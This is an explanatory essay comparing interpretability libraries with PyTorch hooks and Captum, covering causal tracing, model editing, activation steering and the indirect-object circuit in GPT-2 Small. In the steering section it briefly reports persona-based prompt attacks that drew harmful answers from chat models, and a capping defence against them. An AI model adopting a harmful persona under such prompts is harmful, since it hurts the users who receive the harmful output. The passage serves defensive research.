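# Dedicated interpretability libraries compared with PyTorch hooks and Captum

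## What PyTorch hooks, Hugging Face Transformers and Captum provide

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by studying the intermediate values it computes. These values are called activations, and each is usually a vector or a larger array of numbers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens and pyvene are Python libraries for this research. With TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene, researchers can read and change activations during a forward pass. SAELens is a more specialized library that researchers use to train sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features. All four libraries appeared between 2022 and 2024, and researchers use them mainly on language models.

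General tools could already do part of what the dedicated libraries do. PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers build neural networks, has hooks, which run a user's own code during a forward pass. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for distributing pretrained models, returns certain activations on request. Captum, a library from Facebook, scores how much each input or internal unit contributed to an output. The four newer libraries let people do work that was impossible or too tedious with these older tools.

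*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports that most research on the internals of pretrained networks involves inserting experimental code between the steps of a network that someone else wrote. This code may record or overwrite activations, collect gradients, edit the model's parameters or train a small additional network. It needs access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces do not give, so the research concentrates on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

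### The parts of a transformer

Most of those models are transformers. A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. This running sum is called the token's residual stream.

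A layer contains two blocks. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For a given token, each head looks at the residual streams of that token and the ones before it, assigns each a weight, and writes a weighted combination of what it finds into the token's own stream. The second block is the MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"; Ferrando and colleagues use the name feedforward network), which works on each token separately. Leaving out the normalisation steps, layer $l$ computes

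$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h \text{Attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}),$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. The MLP's contribution is itself a sum,

$$\text{MLP}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}}) = \sum_u n_u\, w_u,$$

in which $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the model learned in training and $n_u$ is a single number, the activation of neuron $u$. A neuron thus controls how much of one fixed vector goes into the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream of the last token into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest score marks the model's preferred next token.

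The additions make it easy to write down the immediate effect of an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an activation. If a researcher forces neuron $u$ to the value 10, the residual stream changes at that point by $(10 - n_u)\,w_u$, and every later layer receives the altered stream. The effect on those layers is usually much harder to predict, so researchers measure it by experiment.

### Registering, calling and removing a hook

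PyTorch represents a network as modules. Each module holds parameters and defines a function, `forward`, that computes its output. Modules can contain other modules. For example, a transformer layer contains an attention module and an MLP module, and the MLP module contains several linear maps. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. PyTorch calls a forward pre-hook with the module's input just before `forward` runs, and a forward hook with the input and output just after. Users can attach hooks to modules they didn't write, so hooks work on any downloaded model that runs in PyTorch.

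The user registers the hook on the chosen module and receives a handle. When the forward pass reaches that module, it calls the module through a wrapper named `__call__`. PyTorch's developers explain in a forum post that the wrapper runs any pre-hooks, then `forward`, then any forward hooks. If a hook returns a value, the rest of the pass uses it in place of the original, which is otherwise left unchanged. After the experiment, the user removes the hook by calling `remove()` on the handle.

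A worked example in PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) shows these steps on a single linear module. For one input, the module's three outputs start as −0.5059, −0.8158 and 0.2390. A pre-hook that adds 1 to every input value changes them to −0.5752, −0.7421 and 0.4942. Adding a forward hook that adds the module's input to its output then changes them to −1.0980, 0.6396 and 0.4666. The difference between the last two results is the input after the pre-hook has changed it, so the effects of hooks on the same module are cumulative. Removing both hooks restores the original outputs exactly. PyTorch also has backward hooks, which give access to gradients, the rates at which an output changes as an earlier value changes.

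Hooks are simple, and most of the trouble with them comes from keeping track of them. A hook the user forgets to remove keeps altering every later run, and if a program crashes before removing a hook, the hook stays in place for the rest of an interactive session. To prevent this, Captum's code removes its hooks in a `finally` block, which Python runs even after an error.

By default, a hook receives only the positional arguments passed to a module, not those passed by name, according to PyTorch's reference entry for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*. The Llama code in Transformers passes the residual stream to its attention module by name, so a pre-hook on that module receives an empty input unless its author also requests named arguments.

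### Reversing an answer with three neurons

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use a short intervention to compare hooks with their own library. The model is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, and the prompt is "The truth is the". The experiment forces three neurons in one MLP to the value 10, and the model then continues the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". Slightly condensed, and with different variable names, the hook version looks like this:

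```python
def set_neurons(module, args):
    args[0][:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10

target = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
handle = target.register_forward_pre_hook(set_neurons)
logits = model(**tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

The hook is attached to `down_proj`, the linear map inside the MLP that multiplies each neuron's activation $n_u$ by its vector $w_u$ and adds up the results. The input to `down_proj` is therefore all 14,336 neuron activations for each token, and a pre-hook receives them just before `down_proj` runs. Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 16 is about halfway up the model's 32 layers.

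PyTorch passes the inputs of `down_proj` to the hook as a tuple, so `args[0]` is the array of neuron activations. The three indices in square brackets select every text in the batch, the last token, and neurons 394, 5490 and 8929. The function writes 10 into the existing array, which `down_proj` then reads, so it doesn't need to return anything. This changes what the three neurons add to the last token's residual stream, which changes the input to the remaining layers and therefore the logits.

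To write this code, the user has to know that the map is named `down_proj` in Llama, that its input contains the neurons' activations, and that the hook receives that input in a tuple. Other model families may use different names and arrangements. If the model generates a whole paragraph, the hook runs again for each new token until the user removes it.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues count six lines of code for the intervention with hooks and three with nnsight. They use the example to compare code, and one prompt is weak evidence that these neurons reverse meaning in general. The example does show that a hook is enough to precisely edit three numbers inside an eight-billion-parameter model.

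### Where hooks cannot reach

A hook runs only where a module begins or ends. One of the small networks in PyTorch's note on modules has two linear modules, `l0` and `l1`, and its `forward` function applies a ReLU between them, which sets negative numbers to zero. Because the ReLU is a plain function call, PyTorch lists only `l0` and `l1` as the network's components, and there is no place to attach a hook to the ReLU itself. A pre-hook on `l1` can still capture the ReLU's result, because that result is the input of `l1`. Similarly, a pre-hook on `down_proj` can capture the Llama neurons, because the MLP's `forward` function computes them by multiplying two vectors outside any smaller module and passes the product straight to `down_proj`.

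A module hook can't access a value that the `forward` function computes and uses internally without returning it. Attention weights are the usual example in a transformer. Within one function, the attention module computes how much each token draws on each earlier one, then uses those weights to take a weighted sum. A hook on the module's output receives the sum after the weights have been applied.

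The residual stream between the two blocks of a layer, $x^{\text{mid}}$ in the equations above, is easier to edit incorrectly. In the Llama code in Transformers, this value is an ordinary variable. The layer's `forward` function keeps a reference to it for a later addition and also passes it to a normalisation module in front of the MLP. If a pre-hook on the normalisation module returns a new array, the change reaches only the MLP, and the value kept for the addition stays the same. If the hook writes into the existing array, as `set_neurons` does, the change reaches both, because they use the same memory. The two hooks differ by a few characters and neither produces an error, but they test different hypotheses about the model.

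A researcher can reach a value inside a `forward` function by replacing the function with an edited copy. The copy must otherwise match the original, and the researcher has to update it whenever the model's developers change theirs, separately for each model family. PyTorch also includes FX, which lets a program rewrite a module's computation, though PyTorch's developers warn that some of its advanced features work only on modules that meet particular constraints. With enough work, a programmer can in principle change any value in a model that runs on their own machine.

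### What Transformers returns on request

Transformers can return two common kinds of activation without hooks. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the structure that a model returns after a forward pass. If the user sets `output_hidden_states=True`, the structure includes a list of hidden states, which are snapshots of the residual stream. The list has one array for the token embeddings and one for the output of each layer, each with a vector for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 33 of these arrays. If the user sets `output_attentions=True`, the structure includes the attention weights of every head in every layer, each as a token-by-token table. If the user sets neither option, both fields are `None`.

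Hidden states are enough for a good deal of research. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a model represents the grammatical number of a noun can collect the hidden states for a few thousand sentences and train a simple classifier on each layer. Hidden states are less useful for studying smaller parts of the model. Subtracting one layer's hidden state from the next gives the combined contribution of the attention block and the MLP, but not their separate contributions, and the list doesn't include individual neuron activations. The final entry also needs care because some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it.

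By the time the user holds these arrays, the forward pass has ended. Overwriting the hidden state of layer 16 at that point changes a number in the user's copy and leaves the logits as they were. To learn what the change would have done, the user must get it into the computation before layer 17 runs, and a hook does that. The same holds for attention weights: Transformers delivers them as a record, even though hooks cannot intercept them at the moment when they matter. (Transformers' developers have since rebuilt the way it records activations, which a later section takes up.)

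Models that generate text token by token return the keys and values that their attention heads computed for earlier tokens, and accept them again as input to avoid recomputing them. A researcher could edit this cache between steps, but it was built to save time and covers only what attention reads from earlier tokens.

### Captum and integrated gradients

Captum answers a different kind of question. Its methods are forms of attribution: they score how much each input, or each internal unit, contributed to an output. The best known is integrated gradients. The gradient of an output with respect to an input shows how the output responds to a very small change, but only at one point, and the function may happen to be flat there. Integrated gradients instead compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. For a network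 $F$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The scores satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.

Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* contains a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, three hidden units with a ReLU, and two outputs. The second of its two sample inputs is $x = (0.6886,\ 0.0740,\ 0.8665)$, and the baseline is zero. The first hidden unit is negative before the ReLU, so it contributes nothing. The second and third are

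$$h_2 = -x_1 + x_3, \qquad h_3 = 2x_1 + 3x_2 + 4x_3,$$

and the first output is $F = 1 - 2h_2 - h_3$. Both units stay positive all the way from the baseline to the input, which makes the gradient constant: 0 for the first input, −3 for the second and −6 for the third. Multiplying by the inputs gives scores of 0, −0.222 and −5.199. Captum's code prints the same numbers up to rounding. They sum to −5.421, and indeed the output falls from 1 at the baseline to −4.421.

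The first input scores zero because its two effects on the output cancel. It lowers $h_2$, which raises the output, and it raises $h_3$, which lowers the output by the same amount. The score is correct as a measure of the input's total effect, but it doesn't show these two opposing effects. An intervention can separate them. Setting $h_2$ to zero and leaving $h_3$ unchanged moves the output from −4.421 to −4.065, so $h_2$ accounted for 0.356 of the drop.

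Captum can make that measurement with layer feature ablation, a method that replaces values at the input or output of a chosen layer with a baseline and scores the effect. In Captum's published source code, the method registers an ordinary hook that substitutes the new values, runs the model and then removes the hook. The user can supply any baseline of the right shape, including activations from a different input. Using those activations amounts to a simple form of activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another and watches the output.

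The method returns a score, not the altered logits. Each call targets one layer, whose input or output must be a single array. A researcher would still have to write hooks to patch ten heads in different layers and read the text the model then produces.

### Captum beside the newer libraries

Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, compares Captum with several interpretability libraries and concludes that it offers more than thirty attribution methods and "no intervention capabilities". His table covers three of the four libraries at issue here and leaves out SAELens:

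| Library | Works with any PyTorch model | General interface for interventions | Ready-made methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | yes | no | 35+ |
| nnsight | yes | yes | 0 |
| pyvene | yes | yes | 0 |
| TransformerLens | no | no | 0 |

Poupart built TDHook, a competing library, and states that he chose the features in the table to highlight TDHook's strengths. The column on interventions needs particular caution because it records whether a library has a generic interface for getting and setting values, in the style of nnsight. TransformerLens does not meet that standard, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it lets users apply their own functions to the outputs of model components, and such functions can change activations. Poupart is right that Captum lacks a generic interface, but his claim that it has "no intervention capabilities" goes too far, as Captum's layer feature ablation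 shows.

His count of methods matches Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, which lists 15 methods that score inputs against the model's output, 10 that score the units of a layer, and 9 that score inputs against a single hidden neuron, 34 in total. Captum's developers released version 0.1.0 in October 2019 and the latest version, 0.9.0, on 17 April 2026, according to piwheels' *captum*, a page in an index of Python packages. The project description for 0.9.0 covers attribution, concepts, influential training examples and adversarial changes to inputs, but still does not mention a general way for users to set internal activations.

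### Who built the four libraries

The four libraries are tied to AI safety research to different degrees. TransformerLens and SAELens came out of the alignment community, researchers who work on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, started TransformerLens in 2022, and Joseph Bloom, who later helped to maintain it, started SAELens. Pyvene comes from Stanford University, where Zhengxuan Wu and his colleagues were studying causal explanations of language models. The nnsight team works mainly at Northeastern University. According to its acknowledgements, the US National Science Foundation funds the project, and several team members had support from Open Philanthropy or Manifund, two funders active in AI safety. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also thank Wu for building a version of pyvene on top of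 nnsight.

### Four questions for every case

The sections that follow take up particular experiments and engineering problems, and put the same four questions to each:

1. Could hooks have expressed the experiment?
2. How much labour and error did the library save?
3. Did it bring larger models within reach?
4. Did it create a shared format, such as common names for components or a standard way to store trained parts, that other people built on?

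PyTorch hooks can express the three-neuron edit completely. A dedicated library saves three lines of code and avoids the risk of forgetting to remove a hook. The model needs roughly 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision, so it fits on a single large graphics card, and nobody else has to build on the result.

The answer to the first question will often be yes because, as Poupart notes, most of these libraries rely on PyTorch's hooks at their core. Without such a library, a patient programmer could still do everything it does on a local machine. The case for a library therefore usually has to rest on the other three questions.

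Those three require a judgement about what researchers would have done otherwise, and the alternative was not always bare hooks. Anthropic staff could use an internal system, Garçon, to attach hooks to large models on a remote cluster. David Bau, who leads the nnsight group, had published baukit in 2022, a set of utilities that simplify recording and editing activations in a locally run model. For some experiments, the fair comparison is with a few helper functions like baukit's.

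## Locating facts in GPT-2 XL with hand-written hooks

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used none of the four libraries for one of the best-known interpretability experiments of that year. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they investigated where a language model stores facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching, and hooks can reach every value it reads or changes.

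### Three runs of one sentence

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on it in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researcher records the hidden state of every token after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the sentence describes, and its answer usually changes.
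3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but sets one hidden state, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. All later computation proceeds from this mixture.

If restoring a single hidden state brings back the right answer while the subject's embeddings remain corrupted, that state carried information the model needed. Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ for its probability when the researcher restores hidden state $h$. The total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of $h$ are

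$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

In the pyvene tutorial *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt is 97.6% in the clean run and 2.6% in the corrupted run. In the corrupted run, the beginnings of names such as "Los Angeles" and "San Francisco" are slightly more likely than "Seattle". The total effect is therefore 95 percentage points. If restoring some hidden state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 50%, the indirect effect of that state would be 47.4 points.

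### What the traces showed

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, with ten different draws of noise for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 points. Hidden states mattered most in two places. One was near the output at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its logits from that token. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, "le" in the case of the Space Needle. Restoring the single hidden-state vector for that token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

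The team restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately to find out which part of a layer was responsible. Restoring a single block's output did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues restored a clean hidden state but held the MLP outputs for the same token at their corrupted values, so that the restored information could not pass through the MLPs. Hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name. The researchers also found integrated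 gradients less informative than causal tracing.

The researchers then tested the idea by editing the model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the final weight matrix of one MLP so that it returns a new fact for a chosen subject. ROME identifies the subject from the MLP's neuron activations at the last subject token. It then replaces the MLP's output with a trainable vector and adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. On 10,000 test records, the edited model scored 99.8% on the new facts and 88.1% on paraphrases of them, up from about 22% and 21% before editing. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. However, successfully editing a layer is only indirect evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

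### A small helper around the hooks

The team's released code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, runs on Hugging Face models in PyTorch and includes a notebook for causal tracing. Meng and colleagues write "we hook G" when they describe the restored run in the paper, where G is the model. Tracing one prompt takes about a thousand restored runs, so writing each hook by hand would have been tedious, but a researcher can put the repeated steps into a few functions.

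David Bau, one of the paper's two lead authors, had written such functions by April 2022. He published two Python classes in *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model*, `Trace` for one module and `TraceDict` for several, which together take up fewer than 200 lines. The team probably used this file or a close variant, since it does everything that causal tracing requires. When the user names a module and opens a `with` block, `Trace` registers a forward hook on the module and keeps its output. If the user supplies an `edit_output` function, the hook passes the output through it before the rest of the model receives it. `Trace` removes the hook when the block ends, even if an error ends it.

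The restored run for layer 15 could look like this:

```python
def restore(output, layer):
    if layer == "transformer.wte":       # token embeddings
        output[1:, 0:4] += noise
    if layer == "transformer.h.15":      # output of layer 15
        output[0][1:, 3] = output[0][0, 3]
    return output

with TraceDict(model, ["transformer.wte", "transformer.h.15"],
               edit_output=restore):
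    logits = model(**prompts).logits
```

`prompts` holds eleven copies of the same sentence. Copy 0 stays clean, and the other ten receive different noise on tokens 0 to 3, which make up "The Space Needle". At layer 15, the function overwrites the hidden state of token 3 in the noisy copies with the one from copy 0. One forward pass gives the clean result and ten restored results. The extra `[0]` is needed because GPT-2's layers in Transformers returned their output inside a tuple. To trace the whole prompt, the researcher puts this code in a loop over layers and tokens.

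By default, the helper keeps a reference to the original array, which later code might overwrite. Setting `clone=True` makes it save a copy instead. Setting `stop=True` ends the forward pass as soon as the chosen module has run, which saves computation when the researcher needs only an early layer. Bau later packaged these tools with others in the baukit library.

The team also used the helper to repeat the traces on two larger models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), and found a similar pattern in both. They had to adapt the work to each model. The released ROME code at first supported only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with separate settings for each.

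### The same figure in about 20 lines

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated their library, *pyvene*, with causal tracing. They report fully reproducing the main figure of Meng and colleagues' paper in about 20 lines of code. The figure has three heat maps for the Space Needle prompt, one each for hidden states, MLPs and attention. Each map has a cell for each of the prompt's 7 tokens at each of the 48 layers, which makes 1,008 restored runs across the three maps.

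In pyvene, the user lists the components to change and the kind of change to make to each. For this experiment, the list starts with adding noise to the embeddings, then restoring one or more later activations. The user also supplies the clean prompt as the source of the restored values. The library finds the modules and uses PyTorch hooks to record the clean activations and write them into the corrupted run. The user doesn't need to know that GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` or that their output arrives in a tuple, which removes several chances to make a mistake when tracing another prompt or another supported model.

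The count of 20 lines excludes a separate function of about ten lines that builds the list of interventions. The code is condensed and does not run as printed, because it uses an undefined variable and expects two results from a function that returns one. Arora's tutorial contains the full version, including a class of more than a dozen lines that defines the noise. Wu and colleagues could omit that class because pyvene has since added it as a built-in component.

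The short version also makes it hard to tell how much computation is required. To restore ten MLPs, the code passes the clean prompt to pyvene ten times, but it doesn't show how many forward passes result. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that support for complex interventions reduces efficiency somewhat. The loss hardly matters here, since Arora expects the whole set of maps to take less than a minute on an ordinary graphics card.

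The reproduction traces one prompt with one fixed draw of noise, whereas Meng and colleagues averaged over 1,000 facts and ten draws. It also omits the model editing and the experiment that held MLP outputs fixed. With `TraceDict`, the loop for a single prompt would be about as long as the pyvene version, so most of the reduction in code comes from using any helper at all, and a smaller part comes from pyvene in particular.

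A reproduction is weak evidence that the discovery required the library. Meng and colleagues had already found the result with hooks and done the research needed to choose the settings. For example, they learned that restoring one MLP at a time shows almost nothing, but restoring a window of ten layers works. They also found that the noise has to be large, about three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, because much smaller noise barely changes the answer. In the pyvene code, each of these findings is a single number that Arora could copy. Better evidence for a library would be an experiment that researchers had wanted to do but had given up on, or one they attempted only after the library appeared.

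Wu and colleagues write that baukit and similar libraries can exchange activations between runs, but that doing so requires "sophisticated knowledge and heavy implementations". They also consider code written for a single project hard to extend, maintain and share. These criticisms fairly describe many research repositories, but they concern labour and reuse rather than whether earlier tools could run such experiments.

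### Shifting a model's persona

Hooks remain useful for newer experiments on much larger models. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, applied this to character traits. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, the researcher averages the activations from responses that show the trait, then subtracts the average from responses that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

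Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to study the helpful "Assistant" character that chat models adopt by default. They worked with three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 275 roles, such as a pirate or a ghost, they gave the model five different instructions to play the role and asked it 240 questions, which produced 1,200 responses. They kept the responses that fitted the role well enough and averaged the residual stream over their tokens. The direction they call the Assistant Axis is

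$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model behaves normally and $\bar h_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully adopted.

Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of $v$ at a middle layer for every token. Pushing a model away from the Assistant made it take on other identities more readily. One model, asked to act as an economist, began to claim that it was born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the Assistant made the models harder to manipulate with prompts that ask for a harmful persona. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

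Constant steering changes the model even when it is behaving well, so the team also tried a conditional version, which they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

The inner product $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far the activation $h$ points towards the Assistant, and $\tau$ is its minimum. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the inner product is 8, $h$ stays the same, but if it is 2, the formula adds $3v$ to $h$, which raises the inner product to 5. Capping 8 layers of one model and 16 of another reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. The prompts all came from one dataset of persona-based attacks, so the figure may not hold for other kinds of attack.

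A forward hook can carry out all of these steps, because they read or replace the output of whole layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ordinary hooks to shift a model from one emotion towards another by adding a vector to the output of three layers. The researchers leave the hooks in place throughout generation so that the shift affects every new token.

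Other researchers steered models without hooks or a dedicated library. According to the documentation of steering-vectors, a small steering library, the official code for two well-known steering methods replaces the model's layers with custom wrappers that run the original layer and then change its output. This approach requires a new wrapper for every kind of model and layer, which steering-vectors avoids by using hooks.

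Hooks suit this kind of work because it needs only a few of them, and Hugging Face models make each layer available as a module whose output contains the residual stream. Once the researcher has found the list of layers and checked whether the output is in a tuple, the same function works for any layer. Causal tracing requires more bookkeeping but the same kind of access. PyTorch's modules are much less helpful for a study that has to separate hundreds of attention heads or change attention weights before the model applies them.

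### The cost for newcomers

One possible objection is that these examples come from experienced engineers. Bau could write his own instrumentation, but a student new to the field might spend weeks on it or give up. This would not appear in the published papers, because they include only finished experiments.

The objection has some support. *graphpatch a python library for activation patching* announces a library whose developer got into interpretability by trying to repeat ROME on Llama. The developer found the work painful and wanted to spare others from rewriting a model's code to expose its activations. When a reader asked why hooks weren't enough, the developer agreed that they were, but only because GPT-2 and Llama happen to pass the neuron activations ROME needs to a separate module. With a slightly different implementation, the same experiment would need new model code, and a newcomer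 can't easily know this in advance.

*Implementing activation steering*, a beginner's guide, compares five ways of writing the same steering experiment, including custom wrappers, plain hooks, baukit and TransformerLens. Its author considers TransformerLens code easier for others to read, but warns that the library might not support the chosen model. The author also had trouble getting TransformerLens to reproduce the original model's hidden states exactly, and preferred baukit, which works with any model and removes its own hooks.

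These accounts come from two people, one of whom had a library to promote, so they can't show how many newcomers the older tools kept out. They suggest that a small helper package, *baukit*, removed much of the difficulty of steering and similar experiments. But the package could be hard to find. Bau introduces it as a kit of "David's secret tools" and directs readers to the code for full details. One commenter on the steering guide thanked its author because they had never heard of baukit.

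## Tracing a circuit in GPT-2 Small with TransformerLens

Causal tracing works on whole layers, which hooks reach easily. Individual attention heads are harder to study because the Transformers library computes all the heads of a layer together. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete one kind of sentence, which required separating the model's 144 heads.

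### The task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI). One simple way to solve it is to list the names so far, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The team generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

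The model's score is its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49%, since other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model, probably because it uses a stricter test in which the right name must be more probable than every other token.

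### Path patching

For each token, a head in GPT-2 Small computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold these vectors for all tokens, the head computes

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}}\right), \qquad z = AV, \qquad \text{output} = zW_O.$$

The attention pattern $A$ is a table of the head's attention weights. The output projection $W_O$ turns the weighted sum $z$ into the head's contribution to the residual stream.

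Patching a head's output in the ordinary way measures its total effect, including everything it does by way of later heads. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads influence each other directly, so they developed path patching. Suppose the question is whether head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) directly affects the query of head 9.9. The method takes four forward passes:

1. Run the model on a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", and save the output of every head.
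2. Do the same for the original sentence about Mary and John.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the first pass and hold all other heads at their outputs from the second. Save the query that head 9.9 computes.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the query of head 9.9 with the saved one. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

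Holding the other heads fixed in the third pass stops the change from travelling through them, but it can still travel through the MLPs, which the model recomputes. The first two passes are the same for every sender, so testing all 144 heads against one set of receivers takes at most 290 passes. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

### From the output back to the names

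The team started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads raised the logit difference most by writing directly to the final residual stream. On average, these heads placed 59% of their attention on the right name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team then looked for the heads that affect these three heads' queries, and continued in the same way towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

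| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next one |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
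| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are disabled |

The effect of the S-inhibition heads depends more on the repeated name's position in the sentence than on the name itself. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it kept "John" as the repeated name but swapped the order of the first two names, the logit difference fell to −0.99, meaning the model favoured the wrong name.

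The team did not expect to find backup name movers. When they disabled all three name movers to check for copies they had missed, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

### Testing the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves the sentence's grammar but removes the information about which name appears twice. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

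That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score. A complete circuit should also respond as the full model does when researchers disable further heads. The 26 heads passed this test when the disabled heads were random subsets or whole classes, but a search for the worst case found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original logit difference. Every head in the circuit made a measurable contribution, though some contributed as little as 1%.

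The team also used the circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause errors, since the model works by detecting which name is repeated. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model give the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also leave the MLPs largely unexplained, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled.

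### Hook points and the cache

The code for the IOI study's experiments is in Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, a modified copy of Neel Nanda's library. Nanda's library, then called EasyTransformer, was later renamed TransformerLens, according to an early copy of its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*.

The library loaded a model's trained weights into its own implementation of a transformer. In that implementation, almost every intermediate value passes through a hook point, a small module that returns its input unchanged. Because a hook point is a module, an ordinary PyTorch hook can attach to it. In the current *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda says the key difference from PyTorch's hooks is that hook points "act on activations not layers". For attention in layer 9, the main ones are:

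| Hook point (after `blocks.9.attn.`) | Activation | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | Queries, keys and values | text, token, head, 64 |
| `hook_attn_scores` | Attention scores before the softmax | text, head, token, token |
| `hook_pattern` | Attention pattern $A$ | text, head, token, token |
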